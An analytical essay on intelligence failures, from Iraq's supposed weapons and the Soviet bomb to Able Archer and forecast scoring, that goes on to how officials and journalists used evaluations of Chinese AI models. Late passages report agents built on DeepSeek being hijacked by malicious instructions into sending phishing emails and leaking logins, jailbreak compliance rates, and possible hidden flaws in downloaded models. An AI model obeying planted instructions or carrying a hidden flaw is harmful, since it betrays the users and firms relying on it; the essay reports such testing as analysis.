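The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons rested largely on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who said he had worked on them. German intelligence questioned him and sent summaries to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated nearly 100 reports. The Germans would not let American officers interview him, and only one American official is known to have met him before the war. CIA analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible, but they could not study how he answered questions. A CIA division chief later said that a German officer had warned him in autumn 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's director, denied that this warning had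 reached him.

US intelligence agencies wrote the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 in about three weeks, after senators asked for one before voting on war. It stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. It put the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, although the agencies said they had "little specific information" about it. The Energy Department rejected the CIA's view that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but agreed that the nuclear programme had restarted. The State Department's intelligence bureau found the evidence for a restarted programme inadequate.

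Congress authorised the use of force ten days after the estimate appeared. The estimate helped to justify the war but was not the origin of the policy. Vice President Dick Cheney had said in August that there was no doubt that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and military planning had begun much earlier. Officials presented the invasion as a preventive war that would remove a danger before it grew.

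### What the inspectors found

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear work, and a UN commission under Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. Both teams could visit sites, take samples and question engineers, which the American analysts could not do.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that his staff had made 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. They had traced the aluminium tubes through Iraqi design documents, purchase records and minutes of meetings, all of which indicated that the tubes were for rockets. American analysts had thought the tubes were too precisely made for that, but the records showed that Iraqi engineers had kept tightening the specifications to try to improve the rockets'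 performance. ElBaradei also reported that documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic.

Blix's inspectors visited the site where Curveball claimed to have worked. Satellite photographs had shown a wall across the route that the mobile factories would have used, and American analysts had guessed that it was temporary and meant to deceive them. The inspectors found that the wall was permanent, and they found nothing to support Curveball's account. But Colin Powell, the secretary of state, had already described the factories to the UN Security Council on 5 February.

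The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began having them destroyed. Iraq also could not document what had happened to some of its old anthrax and nerve agent, and the inspectors did not declare the country free of banned weapons. Blix said on 7 March that he needed months, not years, to resolve the remaining questions, but the invasion began on 20 March.

The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no mobile weapons factories. It did conclude that Saddam hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended, and troops later found chemical shells from before 1991. The agencies had been partly right about his ambitions, but these were not evidence of what he possessed. In 2011 Curveball admitted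 to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

### The inquiries and political pressure

The US Senate's intelligence committee reported in July 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It criticised analysts for "layering", or building one assessment on another without carrying over the uncertainty of the first. If a conclusion depends on three judgments, each 80% likely given the ones before, it is about 51% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), but someone who reads only the last step would put it at 80%. Analysts made the same mistake in the bomber estimates of the 1950s when they used a forecast of bombers to calculate the need for tankers.

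Britain's Butler review, published the same month, examined the assessments behind the government's public dossier of September 2002. It found that the dossier had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them, and had left out warnings about how thin the evidence was. It also criticised the dossier's claim that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes for not specifying which weapons. The original report appeared to concern battlefield munitions, but several British newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus.

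The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in March 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It traced the claims about biological weapons largely to Curveball and blamed the agencies for failing to check him properly and failing to pass on doubts about him. It also judged that analysts had held on to the centrifuge theory by explaining away evidence that did not fit it.

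None of the three inquiries found that politicians had ordered analysts to change their conclusions. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had coerced or pressured analysts over Iraq's weapons, and the analysts the Silberman-Robb commission interviewed denied that pressure had altered their judgments. Butler found no deliberate distortion of the British assessments, though he thought producing a public dossier had strained the assessors' neutrality.

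These findings do not rule out subtler influence. Even without instructions, an analyst who knows that the government is preparing for war may question a report that contradicts the case for war more closely than one that supports it. The Silberman-Robb commission acknowledged that the atmosphere had not encouraged scepticism. Three Democratic members of the Senate committee wrote that officials' public statements had put analysts under intense pressure.

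The two American inquiries also left open how policymakers had used the intelligence. The commission had no mandate to examine that question, and the Senate committee postponed it. When the committee returned to it in 2008, a majority found that many of the administration's public statements had matched the faulty intelligence, but that others had left out the agencies' doubts or gone beyond the evidence. Most of the committee's Republicans rejected that report as partisan.

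## Estimates that missed or misread a rival

American agencies have also made the opposite error, by expecting a weapon later than it arrived, misjudging the size of a secret programme or failing to notice that a test was imminent. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence services made a different mistake by searching for signs of a surprise attack that the United States was not planning.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

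The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had repeated its view that the most probable date was mid-1953.

| Date of American estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950–1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | – |
| December 1947 | 1951 | "Doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
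| August 1949 | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the forecasts became more precise but less accurate. The 1948 memorandum, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, calls mid-1950 the earliest date even "remotely possible". The test came about ten months earlier. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, argued afterwards that the error was only a "few months" and that the test had not surprised the agency, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records. That count was generous, because the test came almost four years before the date he had called most probable.

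The Soviet security ministry ran the atomic bomb programme at remote sites and stopped scientists from publishing anything useful. American analysts therefore tried to estimate Soviet progress from the uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. But by 1946 the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

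The analysts had evidence that should have made them doubt the surveys. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. American output was 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure is useful for making uranium metal, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. In 1947 the informant supplied shipping papers for three rail cars bound for Elektrostal, where German specialists were producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported his production figures.

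Analysts calculated from the calcium shipments that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month and seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors. They rejected this conclusion because it required more uranium than they thought the Soviets had. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, trusted geological data more than a spy's reports. But the shipments were direct evidence of what the programme was using, and the geological data didn't measure current Soviet mining. An analyst who assumes that export controls have limited a Chinese laboratory's supply of chips could make the same mistake by dismissing signs of a large training run.

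The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. But the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, and they had captured German scientists and stolen American designs. As late as 1950, the CIA didn't believe that spying on the American project had helped the Soviets.

An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September 1949, so Washington at least learned of the bomb quickly. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, describes the discovery as one of the stimuli for NSC 68, a 1950 report that called for a massive increase in military spending. Soviet leaders had kept the project secret partly to avoid such a reaction. The bomb would have alarmed Washington even if the forecast had been right, so the error mainly deprived officials of time. With better estimates, they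 could have debated their response for several years before the test rather than in the months after it.

### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material. The inspectors found nothing wrong with that material, but Iraqi scientists were secretly working on uranium enrichment, some of them at the research centre being inspected. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Iraq put more effort into enrichment, which is easier to hide.

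Western agencies noticed Iraq trying to buy centrifuge parts and detonator components. They mostly missed a second method of enriching uranium, which used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines from the American bomb project of the 1940s. The United States had given up calutrons because they were slow and used huge amounts of electricity, and few analysts expected anyone else to choose them. But Iraq could build much of the equipment itself, which left fewer foreign purchases for the agencies to notice.

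When the air war began in January 1991, the American target list contained two Iraqi nuclear sites. UN inspectors later found more than 20. An Iraqi defector helped them learn about Iraq's calutrons, which are machines for enriching uranium, and in June 1991 they filmed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. American estimates before the war had generally put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away, but many later estimates put it at one to three years.

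The bombing therefore left much of the programme intact, and inspectors had to dismantle what remained after the war. They could do so only because Iraq had invaded Kuwait and lost. If Saddam Hussein had waited a few years, he might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded. American analysts had underestimated the programme, and in 2002 they were anxious not to do so again.

### Soviet biological weapons

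The treaty that bans biological weapons took effect in 1975 but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and, at about the same time, greatly expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Its scientists worked on diseases including plague, anthrax and smallpox.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. He later led a team that visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which showed that the spores had come through the air. The team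 published this result in 1994, two years after President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

Western governments suspected that the Soviets were breaking the treaty but underestimated by how much. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for such weapons, and they could easily assume that Soviet generals agreed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the size of the programme, which had employed tens of thousands of people.

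The harm from this failure is hard to measure because the Soviets never used the weapons in a war. During those years, Western armies and health services did not prepare for some of the diseases they might have faced. Western diplomats also couldn't press Moscow about laboratories whose purpose they didn't know.

### India's tests in 1998

In 1995, American satellites caught India preparing for a nuclear test. The American ambassador showed Indian officials a photograph of the site, and India called off the test. Indian engineers also learned from the warning what the satellites could see. In 1998 they did much of their work at night, returned their vehicles to the same places before dawn and hid cables under sand and vegetation. The CIA gave no warning before India exploded three devices on 11 May and two more on 13 May.

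The Bharatiya Janata Party had publicly promised before the election to make India a nuclear-armed state, and it came to power that March. American officials treated the promise as campaign talk, and Indian officials reassured them in private. The CIA asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review the failure. He concluded that both intelligence analysts and policymakers had expected the new government to act as Americans would in its place and not risk sanctions by testing. He recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge such assumptions. He also found that there were too few people to study the satellite images.

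Because of the miss, Washington lost another chance to talk India out of testing, though the attempt might well have failed. American officials knew that Pakistan was getting ready to respond, and President Clinton repeatedly urged its prime minister not to test. Pakistan tested anyway on 28 and 30 May.

### The score that measured Soviet weakness

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, Fischer (1997) describes how Soviet intelligence services went on alert that year and began a collection programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for nuclear missile attack. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, is the most detailed American account. The board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75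 interviews for the report, which the government partly declassified in 2015.

According to the board, the KGB already had a computer model that compared the two countries' total military, economic and political strength. It combined about 40,000 weighted pieces of data and gave the United States a fixed value of 100. The Soviet score was therefore

100 × (Soviet strength / American strength).

The KGB considered the country safe at a score of 60 and preferred 70. If the score fell to 40, the KGB would tell the political leaders that it could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The declassified text also contains a claim, whose source is blacked out, that Moscow would have launched a pre-emptive attack within weeks if the score had fallen below 40.

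A ratio like this can fall while a country is getting stronger. If Soviet strength grew by 2% a year and American strength by 5% (invented rates), a score of 60 would drop to 45 in ten years, although the Soviet Union would be about 22% stronger. The weights were also a problem, because the KGB based them on what it thought had decided the Second World War, which lasted years and began without nuclear weapons.

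The KGB analysts' most dangerous assumption was that the United States might attack if it ever became decisively stronger. The model did not test this assumption, so even a perfect measurement of American strength could not have shown whether Washington wanted a war.

Soviet leaders had some reason to worry about their own weakness. The board estimated that after an American surprise attack, they could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required. That would still have been about 1,500 warheads, enough to make such an attack disastrous for the United States. Soviet analysts also overestimated the range of the Pershing II, an American missile that arrived in West Germany in late 1983. They estimated that it could travel 2,500 kilometres, far enough to reach Moscow, and would get there in about eight minutes. Its actual range was 1,800 kilometres, too short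 to reach the city.

The reports from abroad then confirmed what headquarters already believed. Moscow told its officers in London to watch for blood drives and to monitor banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. From early 1983, it required a report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found that the London officers working on RYAN didn't believe an attack was near, but they sent in what Moscow had asked for. They sent one British newspaper report on cruise missiles as a top-priority cable without naming the source. Headquarters praised them for a story about a local appeal for blood donors. An official in Moscow who read these cables could easily have mistaken answers prompted by his own department's questions for independent evidence.

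### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held its annual exercise Able Archer to rehearse the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. This time the script took its forces through each stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads. Soviet war planners had long assumed that NATO would use a large exercise to disguise an attack.

The Soviet response went well beyond what American intelligence had seen in earlier years. Moscow told its officers in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Soviet forces moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and commanders suspended ordinary flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.

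An American general, Leonard Perroots, saw signs of the alert and chose not to raise the readiness of his own forces. The board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance", because nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. If they had put their aircraft on alert, Soviet officers would have seen the kind of preparation they were looking for.

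The CIA concluded in December 1983 that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", the National Security Archive reports. In May and August 1984, American agencies wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. But Reagan concluded that the Soviets might really be scared of the United States and wanted to explore this with them face to face, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013).

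The board later criticised the agencies for settling on one explanation when the evidence allowed several. Soviet leaders might have been using war talk as propaganda, fighting among themselves or preparing for an attack they expected. The board wanted the agencies to give the probability of each explanation and the danger of wrongly rejecting it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, dismissing a real fear of war would have been much more dangerous than taking propaganda seriously.

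### How close it came to war

Historians still disagree about Able Archer, which some describe as one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, which draws on a book by the historian Nate Jones, suggests that Perroots may have prevented an accidental nuclear war. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues instead that RYAN was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. Even the dates have been confused. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, corrected an article that dated the exercise to 2–11 November.

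The board and Miles disagree about how far RYAN had progressed. The board describes a working computer whose reports went to the Politburo every month, but it qualifies many of these details with "reportedly", and the declassified text doesn't reveal its sources, so the score of 45 remains unverified. Part of the disagreement may arise because the name RYAN covered both a computer model and a worldwide search for warning signs, and one could have been running before the other was ready.

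The military alert is stronger evidence because American intelligence detected it independently of defectors' accounts of Soviet fears. It shows that some commanders took precautions, but not that they expected to attack, and American intelligence saw no large-scale mobilisation of the Warsaw Pact. The board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried but found it hard to judge how worried they were. It also could not tell how much the computer had influenced the Politburo, and it found no evidence of war plans based on the score.

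The evidence suggests that some Soviet leaders feared an American attack and that parts of their armed forces prepared for one, but nobody has shown that Moscow came close to ordering a strike. The danger was that a false warning or an American counter-alert might have arrived that week and provoked one. The available records are not enough to estimate how likely that was.

### How often intelligence forecasts are right

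These cases are not a random sample. They are famous because the agencies failed, and a correct forecast rarely leads to an inquiry. For example, American analysts detected India's preparations for a nuclear test in 1995 but missed its preparations in 1998, and far more people remember the failure.

It is also unclear from the record whether overestimates are more common than underestimates, because errors of both kinds can go undiscovered. A missed bomb programme is discovered when the bomb explodes, but a secret programme that ends without a test, a leak or a defector may never enter the record. An overestimate may go unnoticed for decades if nobody can search as widely as the satellites that disproved the missile gap.

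Researchers need all of an agency's forecasts, including the routine ones, to measure how often the forecasts are right. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, came close to this with 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which advises the government, wrote the reports, which covered the Middle East and Africa. Its analysts attached a number to most forecasts, such as 1/10 for "very unlikely", and subject experts later recorded whether each event had happened.

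The Canadian analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The analysts scored 0.074, whereas someone who always gave the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240.

The forecasts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Calibration improved when Mandel and Barnes changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 25% to 10%, though they chose and tested this correction on the same forecasts. Underconfidence was greater on harder and more important questions. In the famous failures, by contrast, analysts were much too sure.

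The results have limits even for ordinary forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded about 20% of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, and about 16% of all forecasts because they had no number. When they added either group back with rough values, the average score was still good, at no worse than 0.097. *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Yirka, 2014) mentions that Barnes had worked at the secretariat, so he was not a complete outsider. In a 2017 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, he and Mandel again found good accuracy and underconfidence, this time in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers.

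Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, object that many of the questions may have been easy. About 96% of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and the experts rated their difficulty only after the outcomes were known. An analyst who predicts every month that two hostile countries will not go to war will usually be right. The Brier score also treats a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad, so an analyst could have an excellent average score and be wrong only about the event that mattered most. About 90 of the Canadian forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%, and the average doesn't measure the harm those errors could have done.

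Tetlock and Mellers also explain why punishing an agency for one famous error can produce the opposite error. After missing a threat, analysts may raise the alarm on weaker evidence, so that they miss fewer threats but give more false alarms, without getting better at telling real threats from false ones. Regularly scoring forecasts would help reveal this, but Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't do so. The usual training may not help either. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* warns that telling analysts only to beware of overconfidence can make them too cautious.

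Mandel and Barnes studied only predictions, which is the largest gap in their work for someone assessing a rival's technology. They excluded judgments about what already existed, such as whether a country had a secret weapons plant. The 2002 estimates of Iraq's weapons were mostly judgments of that kind, and so is a claim that a Chinese laboratory has an unreleased model. An official therefore can't use the 94% figure to decide how far to trust such a claim.

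## Following a finding into government and company decisions

Ministers and executives usually learn about an evaluation from someone else's summary. Whoever writes the summary has to leave things out, and may well leave out what weakens their own case. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are a good case for studying this, because both the results and many of the comments on them are public.

### Two tests and the comments on them

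Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by declaring that American AI "dominates". NIST reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, which gives his claim some support. But the gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, and his statement didn't indicate that it varied by field. He also didn't mention the evaluation's limits. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers stressed that their test settings limited the findings and that later work should cover more.

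He also argued that DeepSeek's weakness shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI had tested models from one Chinese company, so its results are not evidence about French or Canadian models. A model also doesn't become dangerous to rely on because a competitor solves more coding tasks. CAISI's security results support his argument better. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away users' login details. A company could reasonably refuse to connect such an agent to its email, however well the model codes.

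The same announcement reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, although NIST lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Both can be true, since a product can grow quickly from a low base. The growth figure is more useful than the ranking to an official deciding how urgent a restriction is.

Writers outside government also leave out test conditions when they repeat a result. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of tests that used public jailbreak prompts, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model never refused CAISI's requests for help with hacking or online fraud, but does not mention jailbreaks. If these are the same tests, Just Security left out the most important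 condition. Results with jailbreaks show what a criminal could get from the model, but a shop that wants a chatbot needs to know how the model responds to ordinary customers.

TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on local machines rather than through the company's service. That was the right test for an American firm planning to download the weights. But it left out any filters DeepSeek might add to its own service, while the closed American models may have been tested with theirs. Some of the difference in compliance could therefore come from filters rather than training.

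The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, were more careful with Kimi K3 in July 2026. They put "preliminary" in the title of their assessment. They explained that the way they had to host the model limited them to a few cyber tests, and that its overall cyber score had a wider margin of error because it came from a single benchmark. Their main conclusion, that Kimi K3 was well below the best American models at hacking, is still fairly solid because a second test, on a simulated company network, produced a consistent result. The announcement doesn't quote Lutnick or any other politician.

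By then, the press had already published conflicting judgments of Kimi K3. The day after its launch, the news site Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). About a week later, The Decoder ran *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The model was the same, but it had beaten American systems on several benchmarks, including one for building web pages, and then done much worse than them at hacking. The Axios headline went further than Moonshot, the developer, which had said that Kimi K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

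David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on AI, argued for light regulation from two opposite readings of Kimi K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes him calling its first place on the web-page benchmark "concerning" and warning that the United States could lose the race. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* quotes another post saying that the "Kimi Panic needs to stop" and that the United States would keep winning without unnecessary rules. It is hard to name a test result that would have led him to a different policy, though a person could hold both views consistently by believing that America is ahead and that rules would end its lead.

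Democrats also used the findings selectively. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. Khanna (2026) quoted the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, but left out their main conclusion about its skill. He described Chinese models as "potentially only 3-6 months behind", and in a later question attributed this to "some experts". His letter was mainly about CAISI's lack of a permanent director, which looked more serious if Chinese models were close behind.

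### Late results and fast ones

The Just Security author says CAISI's results for DeepSeek-R1 went unpublished for months. He is the only named witness, and he worked at the State Department at the time, not the Commerce Department. The public record is at least consistent with his account, since R1 was released in January 2025 and the published evaluation that includes it came out more than eight months later.

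Delaying an evaluation can change which models are compared. CAISI's published evaluation compared R1 with GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after R1. A report in February 2025 would have had to use the American models available that winter, and R1 would probably have looked much closer to them. CAISI also included a newer DeepSeek model, so its comparison of the best models on each side was fair for September. But the officials who had to react to R1 in the spring needed the earlier comparison, and the public never got it.

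Officials can also drop a subject. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and to publish evaluations as appropriate. Khanna cites press reports that CAISI had left this subject out of its latest evaluations and had been blocked from publishing some assessments, and he asked Lutnick why. If the reports are right, readers can no longer tell whether newer Chinese models have become more or less biased. Outsiders who see only the cyber results might assume that CAISI found nothing else worth reporting.

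The Center for a New American Security report that Huxiu translated takes the opposite approach and calls for a public security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. For Kimi K3, launched on 16 July, the deadline would have been 19 July. The institutes published on 23 July, and even with a week they ran only a selection of their tests. CAISI also took about a week to assess DeepSeek V4. Testers who are ready can therefore publish in about a week, but nobody has yet shown that three days are enough for a useful result.

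Producing an official result quickly has advantages, because politicians and journalists who lacked one relied on Moonshot's own figures and a website where users vote. But a three-day deadline leaves little time to find a broken set-up like the one in Japan's first test of GLM-5.3.

Publishing a preliminary score and revising it later is a sensible compromise if readers can see the revisions. NIST marks the Kimi K3 page as updated on 12 August but does not list what changed. Someone who quoted the July version would need a saved copy to tell whether the figures are still current.

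Faster testing would also need more money. The Just Security article estimates that $60 million a year, about six times the center's reported budget, would pay for regular evaluations of Chinese models. Who controls the results would still be unsettled. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan for three senior officials from the center to report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and to the national cyber director. If the plan goes ahead, Kratsios, who had already publicly accused Moonshot of copying American models, will help oversee tests of that company.

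### The House report of November 2026

The House committees' report of 20 November 2026 is the most detailed public example of politicians using AI evaluations to argue for new restrictions. The chairmen of the two committees obtained documents from three American companies that use Chinese models, received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers. Much of their evidence concerns prices and adoption, which they documented better than the security risks.

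In their foreword, the chairmen base their claims about capability on two findings about GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu (Z.ai). The House Homeland Security Committee writes that an American developer found the model could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also cites NIST's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The chairmen conclude from these findings that the assumption that Chinese models remain "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity.

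The American developer is evidently Anthropic, which had published such a comparison in September 2026. The foreword doesn't name the developer, so readers can't see that the company that judged GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview also sells Mythos Preview. NIST's finding supports a different claim, because the best open-weight model can still be far behind the closed ones.

The chairmen also stress that Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". They are counting to September, when Anthropic reported its test, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, a little over four months after Mythos Preview. The lag on this benchmark was therefore shorter than the chairmen suggest. CAISI's overall estimate of a four-month lag would have supported their point better than one benchmark does. However, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven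 months for cyber skills, which is almost exactly the assumption the chairmen reject.

A change from six months to four also doesn't mark the end of a safe lead, because a six-month lead was never safe in itself. If a model can break into a bank, the bank has a problem as soon as criminals can download the model, however good the newest American model is by then. In an example from the foreword, an attacker breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A few months earlier, CAISI had placed DeepSeek's best model well behind the frontier.

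The Select Committee had already disputed the idea of a comfortable American lead in April 2025, when it put the lead at about three months rather than the "often-cited 18 months", according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. If it was right then, a lead of less than six months was not new in November 2026. The gap may have widened in between, or the committee may have meant different skills. Either way, the two reports don't fit a simple account of China catching up. The committee recommended tighter export controls in 2025, when it said China was close behind. Five months later, Lutnick cited a finding that DeepSeek was far behind to warn against foreign AI.

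The chairmen's argument for restricting Chinese models relies more on a comparison with Huawei's network equipment than on the lag. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that the government should act before it has proof because removal gets more expensive every year. They add that a downloaded model is harder to trace than a network radio, since anyone can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

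The comparison with Huawei has a weakness, because Huawei's equipment sat in the network and carried other people's calls, whereas a firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending anything to China. Even the Just Security author, who wants restrictions, accepts that firms can do this. Such a model could still contain a hidden flaw, which the chairmen point out ordinary evaluations may miss. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" because any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect.

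Uren is right that the chairmen describe a possibility, not a finding, but I think he dismisses it too quickly. An American developer could also plant a flaw, but Beijing has more leverage over a Chinese company and more reason to want a flaw there. He is reassured that the delivery company DoorDash treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file, can prove that nobody changed the file after the developer published it, but not that the developer published it without a flaw. Treating the outputs as untrusted is more useful because it limits the damage no matter who introduced the flaw.

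The report makes 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak lists a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, their removal from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and an end to federal cybersecurity grants that pay for them. The chairmen also want a national programme for American open-weight models. The programme would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

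These recommendations follow from different parts of the evidence. The case for an American alternative is strong and hardly depends on the lag. Uren notes that American models cost up to 30 times more per token, and in August 2026 about 60% of American requests on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Williams (2026) also warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open-weight models. The hacking results mainly support the recommendations on sharing threat information and strengthening defences, because a foreign criminal can use GLM-5.3 whether or not the US government bans it from its own offices.

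### Measures adopted and measures proposed

American officials discussed many more measures against Chinese AI than they adopted. The table lists adopted measures separately from those only discussed, with the latest status of each according to press reports and official documents.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Exclusion of DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems | Adopted, made public in October 2026 |
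| Limits on remote access to advanced American chips | Adopted as an interim rule, 16 November 2026 |
| Zhipu's place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it | In force when GLM-5.3 came out |
| Entity List additions for several other Chinese AI companies | Considered, then dropped by July 2026 |
| Order making American hosts of Chinese models liable for breaches | Considered, then dropped by July 2026 |
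| Sanctions for improper distillation | House bill in April 2026, Treasury warning that summer |
| Ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House chairmen in November 2026 |

The order excluding DeepSeek comes closest to a measure based on a model's assessed risks. CAISI's hijacking results would support it, but neither Mint nor Yeni Şafak links it to a particular test. Many governments have also restricted DeepSeek because they are concerned about users' data, and they would still have that concern if its models passed every test.

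The chip rule doesn't depend on an evaluation of any model. The Blaze's *Embattled Commerce Secretary Lutnick joins Trump on trip to China* (2026) quotes the official explanation that cloud computing lets people abroad use advanced American chips without importing them. The rule brings remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. An error of a few months in CAISI's estimates would not have changed that reasoning.

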